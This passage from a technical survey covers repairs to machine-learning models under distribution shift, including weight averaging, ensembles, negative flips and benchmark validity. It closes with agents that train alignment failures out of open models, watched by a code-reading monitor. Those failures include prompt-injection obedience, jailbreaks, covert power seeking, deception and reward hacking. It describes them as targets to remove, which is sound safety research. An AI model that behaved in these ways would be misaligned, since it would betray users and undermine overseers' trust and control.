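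### Averaging the parameters instead of the predictions

An ensemble of two models takes twice the computation of one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, avoided this by merging two networks into one. Their method, WiSE-FT, starts from a pretrained network such as CLIP, which can classify "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task, by comparing a photograph with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The team fine-tunes a copy on its own data and then averages the two sets of parameters:

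θ = (1 − α) · θ(zero-shot) + α · θ(fine-tuned)

The table shows a large CLIP network's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on five shifted test sets, including sketches, renditions and objects in unusual scenes.

| Network | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of those two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
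| Only the last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Average of that and zero-shot, α = 0.5 | 83.7% | 75.9% |

Averaging two models' parameters is the same as averaging their raw scores if only the last layer differs, but not when all layers differ. Averaging the parameters of two networks trained from separate random starting points usually gives a network that is no better than guessing. WiSE-FT works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot network and seems to stay close enough to it that accuracy remains high all along the line between the original and fine-tuned parameters.

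Kumar and colleagues objected that choosing α may require OOD data, but the choice seems to matter little on these test sets. The best single α for the five shifted sets, picked by looking at the test results, gave 77.4% accuracy, half a point more than the default α of 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning is more sensitive to its learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates whose accuracies differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift, so they could not use ImageNet accuracy to tell which rate would do better on shifted data.

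In the last-layer version, the fine-tuned classifier was more confident on ImageNet, as measured by the lead of its top answer, and the zero-shot classifier was generally more confident on shifted images. An equal-weight ensemble needs this pattern, which the standard model in the running example lacks.

### Why keeping more spurious features can help

Averaging two models' probabilities can recover the right class when both models choose a wrong one, but only if there are at least three classes. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that WiSE-FT correctly classified a substantial share of images that both of its source models got wrong.

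The paper's example is a brown dog on grass. In the training data, brown fur appeared with camels and grass appeared with cows. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur.

| Scores | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

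The two models err in different directions, but the shape pushes both towards "dog". Lin and colleagues concluded that keeping many different spurious features may work better than finding and removing each one, because each feature has less influence when there are many.

Their theory makes this precise for three classes. Two models each have two robust and three spurious features, and they share none. Under shift, each spurious feature independently becomes random with probability p, so it points to any particular wrong class with probability p/3. A single model confuses the true class with a particular wrong one when all three of its spurious features point to that wrong class. If p is 0.9, the probability of this is 0.3³ = 2.7%. The combined model makes the same mistake only when at least five of its six spurious features point to that class, which has a probability of 1.1%.

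The researchers tested the idea on images of digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which perfectly predicted the digit in training. They trained two networks from different random starting points. When each patch's correlation failed with probability 0.7, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. At a probability of 0.9, they scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging gave 29.3%. With one patch instead of 32, averaging helped little because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

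Diversification helps only to the extent that the features fail separately. A new country may change the background, the light and the camera at once, and if all of these point to the same wrong class, having more features doesn't help. The running example has one spurious feature and two classes, so diversification can't help there. In the theory, adding a second model that has learned no robust features can make the ensemble worse than a good first model alone.

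The same analysis suggests one reason why averaging parameters often beats averaging outputs. It uses a simplified model in which one stage selects features and the next assigns them weights. If both networks use a feature, averaging parameters reinforces it at both stages, so it counts four times as much as a feature that only one network uses. With averaged outputs, it counts only twice as much. The extra weight from averaging parameters should help if the features the networks share are mostly robust.

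Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence weakens WiSE-FT too. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, a fine-tuned CLIP network had an average confidence above 70% but was only 37% accurate. A temperature fitted to familiar data didn't correct this, which matches the calibration errors that Kumar and colleagues measured. Such a temperature also can't be applied directly when merging parameters.

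Their remedy, BANG, prevents some of the overconfidence during fine-tuning. It uses label smoothing, which trains towards a probability such as 80% for the right class instead of 100%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Average accuracy on the five shifted sets rose from 63.0% with WiSE-FT to 64.9% with BANG, and ImageNet accuracy barely changed (81.7% and 81.6%). Both techniques also improve the fine-tuned network itself, but the gain seems to come mainly from lower confidence, because dividing an ordinary fine-tuned network's parameters by a constant before averaging brought almost the same improvement.

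### Training models to recognise when they are unsure

The random-background case fails because the standard model stays confident when the feature it relies on stops working. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained networks to output higher uncertainty on unfamiliar input. Their main tasks require a prediction for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera. Each network receives a different version of the picture, such as only its edges, a greyscale copy or a blurred copy. A change in brightness may ruin one of the other versions but leave the edges intact.

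Every network outputs a prediction z and an uncertainty σ for each pixel. The ensemble weights each prediction by the inverse of its variance:

combined prediction = Σ (z/σ²) / Σ (1/σ²)

If one network estimates a distance of 2 metres with σ = 0.1 and another estimates 3 metres with σ = 0.5, the weights are 100 and 4, and the combined estimate is 2.04 metres. A plain average would give 2.5.

Ordinary training did not produce useful uncertainties, since predictions got worse on distorted images while σ hardly rose. The researchers therefore trained the networks again on images with added noise and blur, adjusting σ to match the actual errors and penalising any change in the predictions. They tested only on other kinds of distortion, and σ still tracked the error. They report that the method was considerably more robust than conventional ensembles.

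Yeo and colleagues name two conditions for success: at least one cue must remain reliable at each pixel, and the uncertainties must reflect the errors. A spurious background could break the second condition, because a sharp picture of a forest isn't distorted, so there is no obvious reason for a network's uncertainty to rise.

### Mixing against an attacker

An attacker can make a standard model both wrong and extremely confident, so the ensemble has to limit that model's influence. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, did this by mixing probabilities with a weight α on the robust model:

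p = (1 − α) · p(standard) + α · p(robust)

The standard model's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it can shift the result by at most 1 − α, whereas log-odds are unbounded. If α is at least ½, the ensemble keeps the robust model's answer under any permitted attack, as long as the robust model still gives that answer a probability at least (1 − α)/α higher than that of every other class.

With α = 0.8, the robust model's required lead is 25 percentage points. Suppose an attacker makes the standard model give the wrong class 100%. If the robust model gives the right class 70% and the wrong one 30%, the mixture gives them 56% and 44%. If the robust model gives them 60% and 40%, its 20-point lead is too small, and the mixture gives the right class only 48%. The method therefore works best when the robust model is confident where it is right and uncertain where it is wrong, since the standard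 model can then correct the robust model's mistakes on ordinary images.

A fixed α weights the two models the same way for ordinary and attacked images. Bai and colleagues added a "mixing network", adapted from a detector of attacked inputs, that sets α separately for each image. They proved that if either model classifies an image correctly, some α makes the ensemble correct too. However, the proof chooses α by checking whether the standard model's answer is correct, which nobody knows when the ensemble is in use.

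Attackers can also target the mixing network, because lowering α shifts weight to the vulnerable model. The researchers therefore tested the system against attacks that lower α. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it scored 85.21% on ordinary images and 38.72% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 per colour value. When they submitted the paper, the system was the second most robust entry in RobustBench, a public ranking, and its accuracy on ordinary images was ten percentage points above that of any listed model. The mixing network was robust against the kinds of attack used to train it, but earlier work on detectors suggests that it may not recognise other kinds.

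### Choosing weights for an unknown label shift

The methods above combine models that differ by design. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, start from any pool of fixed models and choose their weights to limit the damage if the mix of labels changes. The team sets a target τ for the ensemble's average loss, here the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. The method then looks for the weights with the smallest "fragility" κ, defined as the smallest number for which

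loss under q ≤ τ + κ · D(q, q₀)

for every possible mix of labels q. Here q₀ is the mix in the reference data, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from it. The team doesn't have to say how large a shift it expects.

Suppose two labels are equally common and τ is 0.35. One ensemble has a loss of 0.10 on the first label and 0.50 on the second, an average of 0.30. Its fragility is 0.38, set by the worst-case mix, in which 74% of examples have the harder label. Another ensemble has losses of 0.25 and 0.37. Its average is slightly worse, at 0.31, but its fragility is only 0.03, so the method selects it.

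Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models on four text-classification tasks. In the most severe test, on film reviews, every example belonged to the class that the models found hardest. Their method scored 36.3%, compared with 32.5% for the best competing method and 25.1% for equal weights. This is an odd test of robustness, because a classifier that always predicted that class would score 100%. Averaged over all sizes of shift, the method scored 40.3% on the reviews, compared with 39.9% for the best single model. Its lead was larger on a question-classification task (74.1% against 71.3%).

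The guarantee covers label shift, in which P(x|y) stays the same. In the running example, every weighting is equally accurate on both labels, so changing the label frequencies does not affect accuracy, and any weighting that meets the target has a fragility of zero. A reversal of the spurious feature changes P(x|y), which the fragility score does not detect. The method also achieved the best worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, 59.7% against 57.7% for the next best, but the theory does not explain that result.

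### What each method needs to know about the shift

None of these methods requires examples from the distribution the model will be used on, but each relies on some assumption about it. In a calibrated ensemble, much of that assumption is built into the robust model. For example, someone who leaves climate data out of a land-cover model has already guessed that relying on climate will lead to errors in a new region.

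| Method | What the team supplies | What has to hold under the shift | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated ensemble | A robust model and labelled ID data | The standard model becomes less confident where its features fail | Two models |
| WiSE-FT | A pretrained model that can already attempt the task, and a fine-tuned copy | The pretrained model stays useful on the new data | One model |
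| Uncertainty-weighted cues | Distorted images for training the uncertainties | Some cue survives, and uncertainty rises with error | One model per cue |
| Adaptive smoothing | A robust model and the types and size of attack expected | Attacks resemble those used in training | Two models and a mixing network |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | A pool of models, labelled reference data and a target loss | Only the frequencies of the labels change | Every model with a non-zero weight |

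## Testing whether a repair holds under distribution shift

A repaired model usually does better on the cases that prompted the repair, because those cases determined how the team changed it. Success on them is weak evidence about other slices, other shortcuts or data from another country. Lee and colleagues could run their small programs on every possible input, but nobody can do that with photographs or sentences, so a team has to test samples. It should choose some that are quite unlike the cases it repaired.

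### Five tests in rising order of difficulty

1. Fresh cases from the repaired slice, such as new photographs of waterbirds in forests.
2. Neighbouring slices, such as waterbirds in fields or on roofs.
3. Other shortcuts that the team knows about, such as a photographer's signature.
4. Natural shifts that played no part in development, such as photographs from a new country or a new camera.
5. A fresh search for failures, with the same tool and budget as the search that found the original ones.

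The first test detects a model that has only memorised the added examples. It needs many cases, because a model that makes no errors on 300 could still have an error rate of about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Passing the test is also weak evidence on its own. In the running example, the classifier retrained with λ = 100 classifies every case in the repaired slice correctly and every other case incorrectly.

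*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses ImageNet's class hierarchy to build tests in which some subpopulations of a class appear in training and others appear only in the test. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others.

The fourth test should include several types of natural shift. A calibrated ensemble, for instance, can do well when a spurious feature disappears but badly when the feature reverses. Each dataset can be used only once, because it becomes development data as soon as the team changes the model in response to the result.

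Only the fifth test can find failures that nobody thought to list. For example, the repaired version of the Go program KataGo would have passed any test built from the original adversary's games. Only training that adversary further exposed the remaining weakness.

### Cases that the old model got right

A repair can also break things that used to work. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a "negative flip" as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test cases that are negative flips. A positive flip is the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

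The table counts flips in the running example when a team replaces the original classifier with one that uses only the robust feature. Each row covers 1,000 cases.

| How often the spurious feature is right | Right before and after | Newly right | Newly wrong | Wrong before and after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 760 | 40 | 190 | 10 | 95% → 80% |
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% → 80% |
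| 10% | 80 | 720 | 20 | 180 | 10% → 80% |

Even in the last row, where accuracy rises by 70 points, 20 cases that used to work now fail. The higher average doesn't make up for those failures if another program or a doctor relied on those cases.

Retraining can flip some predictions even without a repair. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were new errors, called negative flips, swapping one network for the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images. With a smaller network, the negative flip rate was 6.44% between two training runs with almost the same accuracy. To measure how many regressions its repair caused, a team therefore needs a control model trained with the old recipe from a new seed.

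To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues train the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old model got right. This "focal distillation" lowered the negative flip rate in the second comparison from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving those examples more weight in the ordinary loss instead lowered the negative flip rate only to 5.72% on ImageNet, and raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, another image dataset.

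Focal distillation could undo a repair, though. In the running example, the original classifier is right exactly when the spurious feature predicts the correct label, so a model trained to imitate it on those cases would learn to rely on that feature again. It would be safer to imitate the original classifier only on data where the spurious feature and the label are unrelated, and to count regressions separately for each group.

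Later work studies updates that a repair loop might make. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that averaging the parameters of several new models reduced negative flips as well as averaging their predictions did, without the extra computation at prediction time. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studied models that gain new classes. New classes crowd the old ones, so cases near a boundary tend to flip. The paper's method adds a constant to the new classes' scores during training, which forces the model to separate the old classes more clearly, and removes the constant afterwards. It also trains the model to imitate both the old model and an ordinary new one. The negative flip rate on ImageNet fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the error rate over all classes barely changed (32.88% and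 32.76%).

### How choosing a model inflates its result

Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a repair, all with a true accuracy of 80% on the worst group, and measures each on 100 examples from that group. Chance typically moves each measurement by about 4 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 87.5% on average. On fresh data, its score will fall back to about 80%. The best score is inflated in the same way when a team measures one model after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the best score.

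Reporting the result on a separate test set removes this bias, but the repair still benefits from having had the right labels. In the running example, the choice of λ depended on labels that identified the counterexamples. A team that can't get such labels for its own data should expect a worse result than the published one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, looked at how much such choices matter when a model trains on data from several sources, or "domains", and has to work on an unseen one. They compared three ways of choosing a model:

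- Hold back part of every training domain and pick the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave out one whole training domain at a time, pick the settings that do best on the domains left out, and retrain on everything.
- Pick the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test domain itself.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" calls it "oracle" selection when a model is chosen by its accuracy on validation data from the test domain, and doesn't regard this as a valid benchmarking method. Its experiments limit each algorithm to 20 evaluations on that data and don't allow early stopping. Oracle results can be too high, because the choice uses the test distribution, or too low, because the limit leaves fewer hyperparameter settings to choose from.

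"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" introduced DomainBed, a test suite that had nine algorithms and seven image datasets at its release. With careful tuning, ordinary training did as well as the best of the specialised methods. On PACS, which mixes photographs with other kinds of picture, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Part of that lead came from using a larger network, ResNet-50, where most earlier work on PACS had used ResNet-18. This supports the paper's point, because readers had been crediting algorithms with differences that came from networks and tuning.

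"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" repeated its entire study three times, with new data splits, starting points and random searches over settings, for a total of 45,900 networks. Repeating only the final training run would have missed the variation from the search. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the worst-group accuracy of each varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between single runs of the two methods then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the difference between five-run averages has one of 1.9. A 3-point gain is therefore very weak evidence of a better method when each is run once, and it is still inconclusive with five seeds.

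### Repairing one of two shortcuts

Suppose the running example has a second spurious feature that is also right 95% of the time and is independent of the other features given the label. The best classifier on the training distribution now adds up the evidence from all three features, with weights equal to their log-odds, 1.39 for the robust feature and 2.94 for each spurious one. The table shows its accuracy before and after a repair that sets the first spurious feature's weight to zero.

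| Misleading features | Share of training data | No repair | First feature removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Only the first | 4.75% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Only the second | 4.75% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| All training data | 100% | 97.85% | 95% | 80% |

Before the repair, when only the second shortcut was misleading, the first cancelled it out and the robust feature decided the prediction. With the first shortcut gone, nothing outweighs the second, and accuracy in this case drops from 80% to 0%. A test in which only the first shortcut misleads would miss this failure, because the repaired model would score perfectly on it.

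*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in real networks. It introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of images made by pasting a car and another object onto a background. The task is to classify the car's body type as "urban", such as a hatchback, or "country", such as a truck. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and objects at the same rates, so the four situations are exactly as common as in the table above.

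The next table shows accuracy when cases are weighted as in training, and how many points it drops when one or both cues are misleading.

| Training | Accuracy, training mix | Drop: background misleading | Drop: object misleading | Drop: both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
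| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first model stopped after 1 pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model stopped after 2 passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with background labels lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 69.1% on cars where only the object was misleading. It also raised accuracy from about 28% to 40% where both the background and the object were misleading, so the repair would have looked like an improvement if judged by worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore report the accuracy drops separately.

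They interpret a larger drop as greater reliance on the other shortcut. That may be true of their networks, but the drop alone isn't enough to show it. In the three-feature example, the weight on the second spurious feature never changed, and the damage came from losing the feature that had balanced it. Either way, the team has to test the other shortcut.

The two rows for Just Train Twice differ because standard training doesn't learn both shortcuts at once. After one pass, the network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were roughly 71%. Stopping the first model early therefore mostly reveals errors caused by the background, while stopping it slightly later is better for revealing errors caused by the object.

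Ordinary training techniques can have the same side effect. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, reduced the accuracy drop from misleading objects from 11.2 to 4.8 points but increased the drop from misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 45.0 points.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted: models trained on ImageNet use a watermark to recognise cartons. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation photographs do. To test the effect, the researchers laid a similar transparent watermark over every validation image, creating a test set called ImageNet-W. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the original images to 49.4% on ImageNet-W, although its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, accuracy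 fell by an average of 10.7 points.

On ImageNet, repairs for one shortcut again tended to make others worse, but by less. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy lost on stylised pictures from 69.4 to 64.0 points. However, it increased the accuracy lost when backgrounds changed from 5.2 to 5.7 points, and the accuracy gained on the carton class when a watermark was added from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the change for cartons amounts to three images, and the evidence for the side effect is much stronger on UrbanCars.

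### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' remedy starts from a list of known shortcuts and a way to alter each one in an image, such as changing the texture or adding a watermark. Their Last Layer Ensemble shares its earlier layers but trains a separate last layer on each type of altered image, plus one on the originals. Another small classifier learns to recognise how an image was altered, and its output determines how much each last layer contributes to the prediction. Separate last layers keep the alterations from interfering with each other. For example, changing the texture can make a watermark stand out more.

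On ImageNet, the ensemble reduced the drop in accuracy caused by watermarks from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the drop caused by changed backgrounds from 5.2 to 3.8. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost unchanged (76.4% and 76.3%). Much of the improvement on watermarks depended on the classifier that sets the weights. With the last layers averaged equally instead, watermarks still lowered accuracy by 17.8 points.

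The team has to know the number and types of shortcuts in advance and be able to alter each one, though it doesn't need to label them in individual images. The alterations also resemble the test images, since the method trains on images with added watermarks and ImageNet-W consists of such images. Its results therefore pass the third of the five tests but don't show how it would do on a shortcut the team hadn't listed. On UrbanCars, the researchers also used worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data to decide when to stop training every method.

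### Benchmarks that disagree

Teams often pick a repair because it did well on a public benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results and found that the best method on Waterbirds, a form of last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

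The published results came from SubpopBench, which Yang and colleagues built for *Change is Hard* to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They separate an input into core features and attributes a, such as the background, and rewrite the model's task as

P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] · [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] · P(y)

The first factor should stay the same from training to use. Spurious correlations and attributes that are rare in training distort the second, and rare classes distort the third. In another type of shift, an attribute never appears in training. Under this classification, Waterbirds has a spurious correlation but no unseen attributes, while the reverse is true of NICO++. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, since a method that rebalances known backgrounds can't correct for a background that is missing from the training data.

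Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- Standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

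K = ln [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | standard model) ]

The reweighted model is trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to its group's size, so relying on the shortcut does little to reduce its training loss. K is high if reweighting makes the worst group's correct labels much more probable. In the running example, the average log loss on cases where the spurious feature is wrong is 2.27 for the original classifier and 0.50 for the reweighted one, so K is 1.77 per case. Bell and colleagues report K values of 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++.

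ImageNetBG, which changes the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, failed all three criteria. MultiNLI (MNLI), a language-inference dataset, met the first two but not the third. Bell and colleagues don't blame its makers, who designed it for another purpose. Waterbirds and CelebA met all three, but Bell and colleagues think nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because it ties hair colour to a binary gender label assigned by annotators.

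They suggest that a team compute K for its own data and use the method that performed best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their trials, this gave the best result on five of eight datasets, including one tie. But on MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog images, the method chosen this way scored 72.3%, while the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks scored 80.0%. Computing K also requires group labels. The rule is sensible for drawing up a shortlist, but the team would still have to test the candidates on its own data.

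Even a valid benchmark can mislead if it reports only worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the two groups are the ill and the healthy. A model that finds 60 of the ill patients and raises 18 false alarms has a worst-group accuracy of 60% and a precision of 77%. A model that finds 90 and raises 90 false alarms has a worst-group accuracy of 90% but a precision of only 50%.

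### Effective robustness

A model can do better on shifted data simply because it is a better model everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that allows for this:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy

The prediction comes from a trend fitted to many standard models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined such trends and reported a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

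Suppose standard models with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% score 50%, 62% and 74% on a shifted test set. A repaired model with 80% ID accuracy and 68% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of 6 points, because standard models with the same ID accuracy score 62%. Another repaired model has 92% ID accuracy and 78% shifted accuracy, but the trend predicts 76.4%, so its effective robustness is only 1.6 points. The second model is the better one to use on the shifted data, but the first is better evidence that a repair changed what the model relies on.

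The measure depends on the trend holding. In the original two-feature example, when the spurious feature is mostly reversed, the classifier with 95% in-distribution accuracy scores 10%, and the one with 80% in-distribution accuracy scores 80%. A trend fitted to milder shifts would mispredict both scores.

### Where large-scale pretraining helped

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, compared more than two hundred image classifiers using a simpler measure, the share of ImageNet accuracy each model kept on shifted test sets. Natural shifts included sketches and bad weather, and artificial ones included blur, noise and computer-generated styles.

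| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| CLIP, large version | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| ViT-L-16, pretrained without text | 85.2% | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2, pretrained without text | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |

CLIP and ResNet-34 had similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP kept more than twice as much of that accuracy under natural shifts. Only three networks kept at least 90% of their ImageNet accuracy under these shifts, and all three were trained to match images with text. Under artificial shifts, no network kept 90%, and CLIP did worse than the two larger networks trained without text.

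The three robust networks also had large training sets, large image encoders and long training, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. CLIP's 400 million training images may also have included many sketches and renditions, so part of the shift may not have been new to it. CLIP would still be useful to someone who needs a classifier for sketches, but its results don't guarantee that it will work on data missing from the web.

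Li and colleagues' results were similarly mixed. On artistic renditions, a large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet lost 53.2 points of accuracy, while CLIP lost 6.3. On photographs with randomised textures, the two lost almost the same amount (61.4 and 61.3 points). CLIP's accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 points when a watermark appeared. LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images used to train other versions of CLIP, also contains watermarked cartons. The smaller version of SWAG, a network first trained on 3.6 billion images, had only its last layer trained on ImageNet. It lost far less than a standard network on renditions (19.8 points against 50.4) but about twice as much when backgrounds changed (10.4 against 5.4).

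Larger language models still rely on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In several of those studies, larger models relied on shortcuts more than smaller ones did. One proposed explanation is that larger models learn more from the examples, including any accidental patterns. The studies predate the models of 2026, but *Shortcuts in the Tail* still found shortcuts in instruction-tuned models this year.

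### Traces of the camera

Most of the tests above would miss the signals that Stojnić and colleagues studied in 2026, because people can't see them. In the LAION collection, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differ between photographs of birds and those of kitchens.

To measure the effect of such traces, the researchers classified each test photograph by the labels of the most similar training photographs. They ran the test twice, matching the test photograph's compression settings first to training photographs of the right class and then to those of the wrong classes. The difference in accuracy shows how much the traces affect the model's predictions. A team could use this test for any cue it can add to images at will.

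The researchers then recompressed ImageNet's training images so that the settings correlated with the class to varying degrees. The stronger the correlation, the more the compression traces interfered with the network's classification. The network also became better at recognising resized images and camera makes, although the researchers had manipulated neither.

Repairs spread in the same way, since the extra layer trained to hide compression settings also weakened other traces. Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result, but the two findings may be compatible. Compression, resizing and the make of camera all leave faint patterns in the pixels, so a network may detect them with the same internal features, and weakening one may weaken the others. A background and a fire hydrant have little in common, so training a network to ignore one does not make it ignore the other.

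The traces are a weakness under natural shifts, but the repair doesn't help every model. When a ResNet-50 was trained with extra colour changes, blurring and greyscale copies, its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches, but by less than a percentage point on noisy and blurred images. The extra layer brought the largest gains to the encoders most sensitive to traces, such as CLIP. It sometimes lowered the accuracy of DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions and was already among the least sensitive.

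## Repair loops in language models and deployed vehicles

Most of the repairs described so far were made in experiments on image classifiers and small language models. Companies now run similar repair loops on deployed products, including chatbots, agents that read a user's email, and driverless cars. They describe the failures and the changes in some detail but publish much less about how the repaired system performs on cases not used in the repair.

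### Agents that repair other models

ProbeLLM automated the search for a language model's failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, automated the search for repairs. Their agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the developer Anthropic. The agents tackle one kind of bad behaviour, or "alignment failure", at a time and try to train it out of an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

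1. Four "librarian" agents survey the research literature on the failure.
2. Five repair agents work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the result, and all five agents can see the score and the code before their next attempt.

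This continues for up to 48 hours. An earlier paper, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

Chen and colleagues score a repair on three to five benchmarks. For each one they compute the share of the gap to a perfect score that the repair closes:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

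The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If one benchmark rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and another from 0.60 to 0.70, the repair closes 60% of the first gap and 25% of the second, and the geometric mean is √(0.60 × 0.25) = 39%. If the second benchmark had not improved, the overall score would be zero.

For each failure the researchers also held back a benchmark that the agents never saw.

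| Failure | Behaviour to remove | What was new in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | New dataset, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | An unseen family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | Other games from the same benchmark |
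| Deception | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information wrongly | A regulation left out of the other tests |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
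| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The agents mostly refined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one.

One of their methods for reducing deception directly targets a shortcut. The target model could name a country's capital when asked plainly, but repeated a false answer if the prompt contained one. Training it to ignore added text would remove the failure, but the model might also ignore a legitimate request to answer in a certain format. The agent therefore wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the added statement was true. In these pairs, the presence of added text no longer predicted the right response, much as balancing the Waterbirds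 dataset stops the background from predicting the bird.

### How the repairs did on unseen tests

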